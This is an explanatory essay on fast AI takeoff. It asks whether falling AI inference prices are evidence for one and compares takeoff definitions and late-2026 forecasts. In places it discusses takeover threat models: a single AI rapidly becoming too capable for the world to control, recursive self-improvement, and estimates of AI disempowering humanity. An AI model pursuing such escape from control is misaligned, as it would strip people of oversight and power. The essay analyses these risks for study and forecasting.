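# Fast AI takeoff, and whether falling AI prices are evidence for it

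## The claim that falling AI prices point to a fast takeoff

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or from a modest effect on the economy to a far larger one. A fast takeoff is short or abrupt. Takeoff speed is different from a timeline, which is the date when some capability arrives. A person can think human-level AI is decades off and still expect extremely rapid progress in the months after it arrives.

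For most of the debate about AI takeoff, people had little data, but now they have prices. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. Treating that fall as an early sign of a fast takeoff requires several steps of inference, and each of them could fail.

### How companies make and sell AI

A model is what answers when someone types a question into ChatGPT. Altman describes two stages in Rev's transcript *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*. In training, an enormous number of chips process a mass of data for weeks or months to produce the model, which is "really just a file of numbers". In inference, the model responds to a question. The company pays for training once per model and for inference every time anyone uses it. The falling prices discussed here are prices for inference.

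The frontier is the set of most capable models at a given date, so it changes over time. Researchers measure how capable a model is with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems scored in a fixed way.

Models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, often a word or part of one. Providers usually quote prices per million tokens and charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), finance chief Sarah Friar gives the current price of GPT-5.6 Luna as $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, and that of Terra, a more expensive model, as $2 and $12. Summarising a 10,000-token document in 1,000 tokens would cost about a third of a cent on Luna and a little over three cents on Terra. Some models also reason at length before they answer, and providers charge for that reasoning too,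 so the total cost depends on how much a model writes as well as on the price per token.

Ordinary users mostly pay a flat monthly subscription. In early 2025 OpenAI's cheapest paid plan cost $20 a month, according to VIVE's *OpenAI AMA* (2025). The company had also launched a $200-a-month plan, which Windows Central's *Sam Altman says AI prices will drop 10x yearly* contrasted with Altman's talk of falling costs. Subscription fees are a poor guide to the price trend because they can stay the same while the models behind them change completely.

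### Three things "cheaper" can mean

Friar's post happens to contain an example of each.

The simplest kind of price drop is a lower price per token. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80 percent. A customer who sent Luna the same documents on the 29th and the 31st paid a fifth as much the second time.

The price of a given performance level is the least a buyer must pay, at a given date, to reach a fixed score on a fixed test. It can fall while list prices stay the same. Friar describes an analysis of GPT-5.6 Sol, the third model in the family, on the public problems of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments. Engineers changed how the surrounding software retained the model's reasoning and managed its context. The same model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it used one-sixth as many output tokens. Conversely, a model with a low token price can still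 be expensive to use if it needs five attempts and a person to check them. Friar prefers to measure the cost of a successful outcome, including retries, errors and oversight.

A price can also fall because the service costs the provider less to supply. Friar reports that Sol helped OpenAI's engineers optimise the software that serves its models, and that this cut end-to-end serving costs by 20 percent. Customers see only the price, which is the cost multiplied by a markup. If the 20 percent were the only saving behind Luna's 80 percent price cut, OpenAI's markup on Luna would have shrunk to a quarter of its former size. There were probably other savings, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of the price cut came from engineering and how much from a decision to earn less.

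### What Altman said about cost

The standard source for the tenfold figure is Altman's essay *Three Observations*, which Willison (2025) quoted on 9 February 2025. Its second observation is that the cost of using a given level of AI "falls about 10x every 12 months", and that lower prices lead to much more use. Altman compared this fall in cost with Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips, which he gave as a doubling every 18 months (about 1.6-fold a year).

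His evidence was that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. This example doesn't support the general claim, though its problems don't refute the claim either. A 150-fold fall over roughly a year and a half is nearly thirtyfold a year, well above the rate it is supposed to illustrate. It is also a fall in the price per token, while the claim is about the price of a performance level. And the number looks wrong for GPT-4o. GPT-4 cost $60 per million output tokens, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI Chairman Said AI Model Costs Fell 100-Fold in 18 Months* (2026), so a 150-fold fall implies a price of about 40 cents, which is much closer to the price of the smaller GPT-4o mini than to that of GPT-4o.

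Altman put the point more carefully on a London *Times* podcast the same month. The newsletter The AI Corner quotes him as saying that the price of a given level of intelligence falls about tenfold a year "once it's achieved". That condition limits the claim to levels that some model has already reached, so it doesn't cover how soon the next level will arrive.

He has since gone further, saying in July 2025 that OpenAI was about to deliver "intelligence too cheap to meter" (Fortune, 2025). When OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 72.8 percent on ARC-AGI-1, an older puzzle benchmark, at $0.674 per task, people compared it with o3-preview, an earlier model that had scored 75.7 percent at $200 per task. That is a roughly 300-fold drop in price for a slightly lower score. Altman called it "nuts" and said he had consistently underestimated how fast prices fall, according to the aggregator Aigazine.

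In February 2026, Altman told editors at a briefing in India that the cost of getting a difficult, high-quality answer from OpenAI's models had fallen more than a thousandfold in about fourteen months. Forbes India's *AI is already far more energy efficient than humans at inference* also reports his next remark, which is quoted less often, that he suspected OpenAI could not do it again in the following fourteen. He repeated the thousandfold figure at the BlackRock summit on 11 March, this time for the period from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, to GPT-5.4, and said he might have the dates slightly off. He did not specify a problem or test on either occasion, so the figure is hard to check. Independent measurements are desirable because he runs a company that sells tokens, though that is hardly a reason to think prices haven't fallen.

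### What he said about takeoff

On 31 January 2025 (Reece, 2025), Altman and colleagues answered questions from the public on Reddit. In one reply, Altman wrote that "a fast takeoff is more plausible than i thought a couple of years ago" and that it was probably time to write something about it (reproduced by VIVE).

The question on Reddit was about recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI could improve AI, which would then improve it further. Maginative's *Key Takeaways from OpenAI's Reddit AMA* ties the remark to the same subject. *Three Observations* came out nine days later, so a reader might take it for the promised piece and connect the two remarks. Prices did come up in the Reddit session, but in a different exchange, when someone asked whether the $20 plan would become more expensive and Altman said he hoped to lower its price over time.

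*Three Observations* never mentions takeoff. Altman wrote that "the world will not change all at once; it never does," and he expected people to spend 2025 much as they had spent 2024. His first observation, that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, also weighs against an abrupt takeoff in ability. Taken literally, it means that each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. If costs fall tenfold a year, a fixed budget buys one such increase each year, and ability rises steadily. His third observation is that the social and economic *value* of such steady gains grows faster than exponentially, so the essay better supports an argument for an economic takeoff than for a takeoff in ability.

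The same two claims appeared close together again a year later. In the week of the thousandfold claim in India, Altman told an audience in New Delhi that "it's going to be a faster takeoff than I originally thought". Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* (2026) describes the setting, and The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"* gives his reason: the AI OpenAI uses internally was speeding up its research. As in the earlier case, he based the prediction on AI doing AI research, and the discussion of cost took place elsewhere.

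So Altman does not seem to have drawn the inference himself, and his view of takeoff is not entirely settled. In July 2026 he described the present as a singularity already under way, but one that follows a continuous exponential curve with no single point of ignition, according to 茄子 (2026), in *奥尔特曼最新访谈*, a Chinese summary of the interview. 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), another Chinese account, reports that in August he conceded that after GPT-4 he had expected the software industry to change quickly and had underestimated the inertia of people and companies. It adds that he still works through his own email in the old way. ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reports that in December he said progress had accelerated during the year and would do so again in 2027. These remarks can all be true, since AI's abilities can improve faster while the economy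 changes slowly, but whether they suggest that a *fast takeoff* is happening depends on how the term is defined.

### Who does draw it

Explicit statements of the full inference from falling AI prices to a fast takeoff are hard to find. Most people who discuss the price trend are giving business advice. The AI Corner, for example, tells founders to build products they can't yet afford to run. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, said in March 2026 that the cost of running a leading model had dropped 100-fold in 18 months, and Broadband Breakfast reports that he drew a conclusion about the price of a customer service call.

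People who expect a fast takeoff tend to cite evidence other than falling prices. In *AI Slow vs. Fast Takeoff, Defined*, David Shapiro says he believes in a fast takeoff that takes about three years. He relies on data from METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI models can complete. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz sees a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027 and relies on what AI companies report about their internal pace of development.

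Friar comes closest to making this claim. She says that more capable models help OpenAI's teams find new efficiencies, which lower the cost of serving customers and let the same infrastructure support more work. Wider adoption brings in revenue, which pays for the next round of research. "These gains compound," she writes. She is describing a business and doesn't mention takeoff, but readers who already worry about a fast takeoff will recognise the feedback loop.

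### The argument in five steps

Any full statement of the argument is therefore a reconstruction. In its strongest form it goes like this:

1. The price of a given performance level falls very fast.
2. The fall reflects technical progress.
3. That progress also moves the frontier.
4. Cheaper AI speeds up further progress.
5. So a fast takeoff is more likely.

Altman has at various times said things close to most of these claims, which may be why people credit him with the whole argument. On (2), he told the BlackRock audience that the savings came from better models, more efficient low-level code and better data centre design. Prices can also fall without technical gains like these, because of a price war or because a company is willing to sell at a loss.

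Altman's own remarks give step (3) the least support. In an exchange published in Forbes India's *Sam Altman On Future Of AI Models India And Democratizing Power*, he told editors in India that nobody could build a frontier model for $10 million, and that doing so had, if anything, become harder because computing and overall costs had risen. At the BlackRock summit, he said that the United States led on the most capable models, while China led on the cheapest inference for a model two generations old. If he is right, making old abilities cheap and reaching new ones are at least partly separate skills, so rapid progress in the first is weaker evidence about the second than it looks.

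Friar's example of Sol cutting the cost of serving OpenAI's models is very direct evidence for (4), since an AI model helped make AI cheaper. But a single saving of 20 percent can't show that each round of improvement makes the next one come sooner or go further, which a takeoff requires.

How much the argument depends on (3) varies with the kind of takeoff. If takeoff means a leap in ability, the argument needs (3), because lower prices don't make an old model smarter, except insofar as people can afford to run it longer or in greater numbers. If takeoff means a sudden change in the economy, the argument might need very little of (3), because today's models at a hundredth of the price could upend many industries even if the best models stopped improving.

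## Choosing a definition of fast takeoff that evidence can test

People who argue about whether takeoff will be fast often mean different things by "fast". *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* is a catalogue of about a dozen entries, posted on a forum for AI safety researchers. Its author compiled it after asking people to spell out the term and finding that they meant something quite different from what they had seemed to mean.

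"Fast takeoff" is hard to define partly because it covers three separate properties. These are how long the change takes (speed), whether it happens without jumps (continuity), and whether one developer pulls far ahead or many advance together (concentration). For example, a takeoff could be quick, smooth and spread across a hundred companies, or AI could improve slowly for decades and then leap ahead at a single company.

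### Bostrom: time on a clock

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the most literal definition. Takeoff starts when a machine roughly matches the intellectual ability of a representative adult with the usual information sources and technological aids. It ends with strong superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as "a level of intelligence vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days.

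He chose these bands by how much time people would have to react. A slow takeoff would give governments time to try one response after another and train new experts, while the outcome of a fast one could be settled before anyone noticed anything unusual. A two-year takeoff counts as moderate by this standard, though most people would find it frighteningly fast.

Bostrom also gave a formula for the speed:

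rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If effort doubles and the system also becomes twice as hard to improve, progress continues at the same rate. Bostrom expected effort to increase sharply once AI reached human level, first because it would attract more money and attention, and later because the AI would do much of the work itself. He used the term "crossover" for the point where the AI's own work becomes the main source of its improvement. He also thought recalcitrance might fall around human level, so he considered a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one.

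*Superintelligence 6*, a set of reading group notes on Bostrom's book, illustrates how far an ordinary tool is from crossover. If Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster and its employees spend 0.5 percent of their working hours searching, they save 0.05 percent of their time, so the next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast. In the discussion below the notes, one participant doubts Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. Bostrom imagined a new human-level AI that could suddenly read the whole internet or expand onto much more hardware. The participant objects that its developers would probably have already used those advantages to get it to human level. This objection has held up well, since companies trained today's models on a large part of the internet from the start.

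The formula also shows that a price series alone is not enough to judge how hard an improvement was. A tenfold annual fall in price is a rate of improvement, but it doesn't measure the effort that went into it. A fall that took three times as many researchers as last year's is less impressive than one that took the same number.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson: one project or a whole economy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, described a "hard takeoff", or "foom", in which a single AI rapidly becomes too capable for the rest of the world to control. He proposed recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, though he later suggested that a hard takeoff didn't require it.

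The economist Robin Hanson disagreed with him at length, including in a live debate that the trading firm Jane Street hosted in 2011. His disagreement is mostly about concentration rather than speed, because he thinks no project, or small set of projects, will outstrip the rest of the world. In his economic model, expensive machines at first do only the jobs where they have the greatest advantage over people. They then gradually take over most jobs, and world output could end up doubling within months. Prices matter in this model because a machine's cost helps determine which jobs it takes.

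Eric Drexler, who expects AI to develop as a collection of specialised services, treats self-improvement as a matter of degree. At one extreme the entire world works on improving a system, and at the other the system improves only itself. OpenAI's use of its model Sol to help cut serving costs is somewhere in between.

Continuity has to be measured separately from speed, because a curve with no jumps can still become extremely steep. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies technological trends, measures a jump by how many years of past progress would have been needed to match it. If scores on a test had been rising by 5 points a year and a new model added 30, that would be a jump of six years. By this measure, a takeoff is continuous if it roughly follows the trend of past progress. But it is hard to decide which past trend to extrapolate. Someone who projected the growth of the 1700s forward,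 for example, would not have predicted the industrial revolution.

### Christiano: the order of two doublings

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2018 to define takeoff by its effect on the economy. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. The four years must end first because almost any four-year period that contained a one-year doubling would also count as a doubling. Takeoff is fast if a one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year one. If output never doubles in a single year, *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* treats this as no takeoff. Christiano expected the same pattern at other scales, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

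A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year. Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output has taken to double since the year 0. The fastest doubling took 15 years and ended in 1975, which is growth of under 5 percent a year. So even a "slow" takeoff would bring growth about four times as fast as during the fastest doubling on record.

A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense could also be over quickly. Suppose world output doubled between the start of 2030 and the start of 2034, then doubled again by the start of 2035. That would count as a slow takeoff, though it would take only five years. The point of the definition is that very fast growth comes before even faster growth, which gives people some warning.

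History mostly fits this pattern. The largest drop between consecutive doubling times on Christiano's list is from 600 years to 200, a threefold shortening. A fast takeoff would need more than a fourfold one. Daniel Kokotajlo looked for sharper accelerations in the historical record for the research group AI Impacts. One possible case is the beginning of agriculture, around 9000 BC, though evidence for output that long ago is sparse. The three centuries after 1300 narrowly fail to qualify.

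Christiano's definition can label gradual technical progress as a fast takeoff, which is a more serious problem than the complaint that "slow" is a misleading name. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI may be too small a part of the economy to affect total output until just before it dominates. Suppose AI accounts for 0.1 percent of world output and quadruples every year, while everything else grows by 3 percent a year. After four years, total output is up by only 38 percent. The first one-year doubling begins about halfway through the fifth year, and no four-year doubling is completed before then. This is a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense, even though the AI sector has grown at the same rate throughout.

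*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that people rely too much on economic growth to measure either. One reason it gives is that AI could take the world past a point of no return before growth accelerates.

World output is also a poor measure of very large price falls. Suppose people spend half their money on things that AI then makes ten times cheaper, while other prices stay the same. The same money would now buy about 1.8 times as much of the original basket of goods. If AI made those things ten thousand times cheaper, the same money would buy 2.0 times as much. The extra thousandfold price cut adds only about a tenth because almost all the remaining cost is in the things that didn't get cheaper.

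Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree mostly about what happens before anyone builds a powerful artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano says he expects weaker AI to have radically transformed the world by then, whereas believers in a fast takeoff think something will prevent this. People sympathetic to Yudkowsky reply that a four-year doubling of the economy is a very specific prediction. Even if institutions are more competent and AI progress is smoother than Yudkowsky believes, the economy might not double in time.

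The absence of an economic boom counts against the idea that weak AI transforms the economy early. It doesn't show that AI will improve in a sudden jump, because AI's abilities might be rising steadily while companies are slow to use them.

### Davidson and the AI Futures Project: time between milestones

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* avoids part of this problem by measuring what AI could do rather than what companies use it for. It measures the time from AI that can readily perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that can readily perform all of them. "Readily" means roughly that an organisation could switch to AI within a year if it tried, and that the switch would be profitable. Profitability depends on price, so a model that can do a job but costs ten times a worker's wage doesn't count yet.

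The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works, uses milestones that are mostly internal to AI companies. In the December 2025 version of its forecasting model, an automated coder is an AI that can replace all the programmers at a leading AI developer, and a superhuman AI researcher can replace the human researchers too. Another milestone is AI that performs at least as well as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence must surpass the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. A forecaster can then estimate the time between any two of these milestones.

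These definitions leave less room for argument about adoption, but they are harder to check. National statistics offices publish output figures every year, but none publishes the share of cognitive tasks that AI could profitably do.

### One invented future, several verdicts

The table below is an invented history of a takeoff. World output grows by 3 percent a year until 2031.

| Year | Growth in world output | Progress in AI |
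|---|---:|---|
| 2031 | 8% | 1 January: AI can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks |
| 2032 | 12% | |
| 2033 | 18% | 1 January: AI can replace all programmers at the leading developer |
| 2034 | 25% | |
| 2035 | 32% | |
| 2036 | 50% | 1 January: AI can replace all AI researchers<br>1 March: AI matches a typical adult across the board<br>6 March: AI can readily do every cognitive task<br>10 March: strong superintelligence |
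| 2037 | 110% | |

This takeoff is slow on Christiano's definition, because output grows about 2.2-fold in the four years from the start of 2032 to the end of 2035, before it first doubles in a single year. On Bostrom's definition, the takeoff lasts nine days, which is fast. On Davidson's, it lasts a little over five years. On the AI Futures milestones, it takes three years and two months to get from the automation of programming to superintelligence, but only ten weeks from the automation of AI research.

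Whether this takeoff is continuous depends on the measure. Economic growth speeds up every year from 2031, but AI's general ability makes an enormous jump in March 2036. The table doesn't show how concentrated that ability is among developers. Yudkowsky's description fits if one developer has the March system and nobody else comes close, but Hanson was closer if twenty rivals build similar systems the same week.

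Now suppose companies are slow to adopt AI, so growth stays at 3 percent until the end of 2036 and then jumps to 110 percent. The takeoff is now fast on Christiano's definition, even though AI itself has developed in the same way and on the same dates as before.

### What forecasters expected in late 2026

In November 2026, many people revised their forecasts after reading METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

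Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of the redacted material had more than one plausible interpretation. A doubled pace is a long way from a takeoff of days or weeks, and it would matter most if the acceleration continued.

In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview published on 16 November, Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He also thought the risk of AI disempowering humanity in that year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking for himself.

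Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes Christiano saying that AI's performance on research tasks in mathematics and computer science, and the findings from METR and Anthropic, had changed his mind about how quickly AI could progress. Christiano said the data were consistent with the pace of progress having roughly doubled in 6 to 12 months, even with diminishing returns and limited computing power. He added that his most obvious past mistake was expecting slower progress. In an earlier interview with Patel, his timelines had been much longer, at 15 percent by 2030 and 40 percent by 2040.

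Christiano made a similar case in a series of public lectures that month, reproduced in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). He says that any probability of an AI takeover is a subjective opinion, because there is no quantitative model or set of comparable past events to calculate it from. His one-in-three figure for superintelligence presumably deserves similar caution.

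That figure is a timeline, but it also bears on takeoff speed. World output is nowhere near doubling in four years. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and soon caused output to double within a year, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition, which he introduced to explain why he expected a slow takeoff.

Other forecasters disagree about whether AI can accelerate its own development without more chips. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel asked Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, about a software-only singularity, in which AI keeps finding ways to do better research with a fixed amount of computing power and roughly fixed real-world data. Erdil described this as something like ten years of progress in six months. He gave it a 10 to 20 percent chance of happening in the next three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. Kokotajlo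 also thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027. Patel summarized Erdil's median date for full automation as 2040.

Patel says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that he expects superintelligence by 2030. But he and Christiano also discussed in their interview why AI companies' revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled.

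Mowshowitz thinks some people have now overreacted. In *AI #194*, he says there is a real chance the world passes a point of no return in 2027, but he tells readers to be prepared to reach 2029 with things looking mostly normal. He also says the debate needs better definitions.

### Which definitions prices can help test

| Definition | What someone would have to observe | What prices can contribute |
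|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | The dates of human-level AI and strong superintelligence | Very little, as long as AI is below human level and the clock hasn't started |
| Yudkowsky | One AI system outstripping the rest of the world | Very little, since a developer can keep its best system to itself |
| Hanson | Output doubling within months while many developers keep pace | Which jobs AI can do for less than a person's wage |
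| Continuity | A departure from the past trend | A test for jumps in price, though not in ability |
| Christiano | World output, year by year | Nothing directly, because cheaper AI counts only if output grows |
| Davidson | The share of cognitive tasks AI could profitably do | When AI becomes cheap enough for tasks it can already do |
| AI Futures Project | How much of a developer's work AI can do, then how far it exceeds human experts | How many AI workers a developer can afford to run |

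Price data is most clearly useful with Davidson's definition. Suppose a task costs $50 in wages, and AI can complete it for $400. If the cost per completed task falls tenfold a year, AI becomes cheaper than the worker in about eleven months. Like Altman's tenfold figure, this calculation applies only to what some model can already do. Prices can therefore help to date the start of Davidson's takeoff, when AI can readily do 20 percent of tasks, but they are much less useful for predicting when AI will manage the hardest ones. If cheaper AI makes the takeoff start earlier but not end earlier, the takeoff gets longer.

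Tobias Baumann, who writes about risks from advanced AI, proposed measuring takeoff by how quickly autonomous AI's share of world economic activity rises. This measure doesn't require deciding when AI has reached "human level". But falling prices can distort it if the share is based on spending. If the price of AI falls tenfold and people use five times as much, spending on AI halves even though AI is doing far more work.

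Christiano's definition is probably the best choice for claims about the economy, despite its flaws, because anyone with the output figures can apply it. Claims about ability are better stated as the time from fully automated AI research to superintelligence, which is close to what Kokotajlo and Erdil were arguing about. Prices are only indirect evidence about that interval, for instance because they affect how much research AI can do on a given budget.

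AI prices may also not show an acceleration that has already begun, because unreleased models have no market price. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz says that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there was a single step up with Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

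## Measuring how fast AI is getting cheaper

The best current estimate, from the research group Epoch AI, is that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year. Other serious estimates range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year. They differ so much mainly because people make different choices when they turn a list of prices into an annual rate.

### From a price list to an annual rate

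When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, it scored 86 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) has the data needed to calculate how fast the price of using a model that scores that well fell.

The first choice is whether to measure the price per token or per test question. Epoch used the price per million tokens, averaging the input and output prices with three times as much weight on input. Companies publish these prices, which makes them easy to collect. But they don't reflect how many tokens a model uses, so Epoch left reasoning models out of this analysis. Measuring the price per test question solves this problem by including the number of tokens used.

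*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) proposes measuring the expected cost of getting one correct answer, including the cost of failed attempts. If a model costs 2 cents per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time, a correct answer costs 8 cents on average. This doesn't include the cost of paying someone to check which answer is correct.

The next step is to choose a fixed performance level, here 86 percent on MMLU. As with Altman's tenfold figure, some model must already have reached that level.

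Then comes the search for the cheapest model. Epoch went through the models in order of release and kept each one that reached the score at a lower price than every earlier model that had reached it. For GPT-4's score on MMLU, five models survive:

| Date | Cheapest model scoring at least 86% | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---:|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| 6 November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
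| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | $7.50 |
| 23 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | $2.19 |
| 5 February 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.18 |

These prices fall by a ratio rather than by a fixed number of dollars, so the sensible thing is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the price:

log(price) = a − b × (years since the start)

The price then falls by a factor of e^b each year. For these five models, b is about 2.75, and e^2.75 is about 16, so the price of matching GPT-4's MMLU score fell about 16-fold a year.

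The last choice is the time window, which matters a great deal with so few data points. If the series had ended in May 2024, before Gemini 2.0 Flash, the estimated price decline would have been about sevenfold a year, less than half the estimate with that one cheap model included.

The choice of test matters just as much. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, Epoch found that the price of matching GPT-4's score fell 40-fold a year. Some of the variation between tests is noise in the scores. Epoch's GPQA Diamond results differed from another group's results for the same models by an average of 2.9 percentage points. Claude 3 Haiku exactly matched GPT-4's score of 33 percent, so a result one point lower would have removed it from the series.

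When the data points are scattered, even the method of fitting a line can change the estimate of how fast prices fall. On the coding test Aider Polyglot, three standard methods applied to the same data give halving times of 2.43, 1.41 and 1.03 months, or annual price falls of about 31-fold, 365-fold and 3,200-fold.

### Epoch's 2026 estimate

The 13-fold figure comes from *The Plunging Price of Thought*, a report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman that Epoch published in September 2026. Roodman and Bye (2026) summarise the report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. Emberson and Roodman counted the tokens that models actually used, which let them include reasoning models.

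They used five tests, which Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* lists:

- a mock version of the AIME, a mathematics competition;
- the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of much harder mathematics problems;
- GPQA Diamond;
- chess puzzles;
- puzzles based on a mystery game.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) looks for the cheapest way to reach each score on each test at each date since 2023. The search covers reasoning settings and token budgets as well as models. This matters because a model that thinks briefly might reach a modest score for a small fraction of what it costs at full effort. A list of token prices would not show that saving.

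On average, the price of a given score fell 47 percent a quarter. After one quarter, 53 percent of the price is left, so after four quarters the price has fallen by a factor of (1/0.53)^4, which is about 12.7. The same arithmetic converts their other results:

| | Fall per quarter | Fall per year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average | 47% | 13-fold |
| Games | 39–43% | 7- to 10-fold |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16- to 19-fold |
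| When a level is first reached | 66% | 75-fold |
| Two years later | 32% | 4.7-fold |

The last two rows are the most useful to a forecaster. The later rate is half the earlier one in percentage terms, as Roodman and Bye say, but only a little over a third of it on a logarithmic scale, which measures how many times cheaper something gets.

The task in the earlier example costs $50 in wages and $400 with AI. If the AI price falls at a steady tenfold a year, AI becomes cheaper after about eleven months. If a model has only just learned to do the task and the price falls at the initial rate, it takes about six months. If the ability is already two years old, it takes sixteen. A single annual rate is therefore a poor guide to when a particular job becomes cheap to automate.

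According to Pplware, the slowdown appeared on only three of the five tests, where prices fell fastest just after a level was first reached. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up, but the report didn't test this explanation.

Emberson and Roodman warn against treating their figures as exact, because they have only three years of data and could reasonably have averaged it in several ways. They also note that their hypothetical buyer switches to the cheapest option for every task as soon as it appears, while real customers rarely do and so save less. Roodman and Bye say coarser evidence suggests that the same rate goes back to November 2021. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* says the pre-2023 figures were extrapolated from the later trend and outside research, so those figures add little independent support.

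The price of reaching a test score may be only part of what a buyer pays for work they can rely on. In a comment under the summary, a reader called Mira distinguishes the price of thinking from the "price of trust", which includes retries, checking software and a person who signs off the result. She expects the price of trust to fall much more slowly. That seems right for most office work, since a reviewer's hourly wage doesn't fall when tokens get cheaper. If a task takes $1 of inference and $4 of human checking, a 13-fold fall in the price of inference cuts the total by 18 percent, from $5 to about $4.08.

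### The 725-fold example

Roodman and Bye give a much steeper example of the trend. In early 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Just under eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, which they calculate as a 725-fold fall. The score is adjusted for the 25 percent that random guessing among four options would get right, so it corresponds to 25 + 0.75 × 75 = 81.25 percent correct.

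A 725-fold fall in eighteen months is about 80-fold a year, six times the average rate in the same report. Prices fall fastest when a level is new, so such a steep fall is not suspicious in itself, but quoting it as typical exaggerates the trend.

It is also unclear which model the comparison starts from. Roodman and Bye call it o3 and date its release to 31 January 2025, and Pplware repeats both. OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller model, on that day, and released o3 in April. Either the name or the date must be wrong, and the date suggests the model was o3-mini. If it was really o3, the fall took about fifteen months and the annual rate was closer to 190-fold.

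The comparison may be just as sensitive to its end point. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 percent on 30 July 2026, almost exactly eighteen months after 31 January 2025. If the $0.0004 reflects the new price, Luna was only 145 times cheaper the day before the cut, a fall of about 28-fold a year. A trend fitted to many models and scores depends much less on one company's pricing decision than a comparison between two models does.

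### Why other estimates differ

Epoch AI's 2025 analysis estimated that prices were falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. People still quote these numbers, but the data stop in February 2025. The median rose to 200-fold when the analysis included only data from January 2024 onward, which seemed to show that the decline was accelerating.

The 2026 results suggest that at least part of the faster fall in prices after January 2024 is due to the age of the performance levels measured. The price of reaching a level falls fastest when the level is new, and levels that models first reached in 2024 were still new when Epoch measured them. Age can't explain all of it, because Epoch found faster falls after January 2024 even for levels that models had reached earlier. The switch from measuring price per token to price per question may also have contributed. When Epoch compared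 the two in 2025, they mostly gave similar rates, but in the case where they differed most, the price per token fell 400-fold a year while the actual cost of running the test fell 200-fold a year.

The 900-fold figure deserves particular caution because it is extrapolated from seven months of data. It is based on the price of matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, which fell about 60-fold in Epoch's data, from $7.50 to $0.12, across four models released in that time. Prices would have had to keep falling at that pace for another five months to reach the annual figure. The figure also depends heavily on the fourth model, Microsoft's small Phi 4. Without it, the rate would be about 30-fold a year, though Epoch wouldn't have published a trend line with fewer than four points.

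Prices fall at a different rate for each level of performance, and anyone who checks enough tests and thresholds will find a very high rate, so quoting only the highest is a mistake. The slowest declines in the same data are about ninefold a year, for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on tests of general knowledge and coding. Rates also vary widely when measures count failed attempts. The expected cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but only about 3.2-fold a year on the harder problems of AIME 2024.

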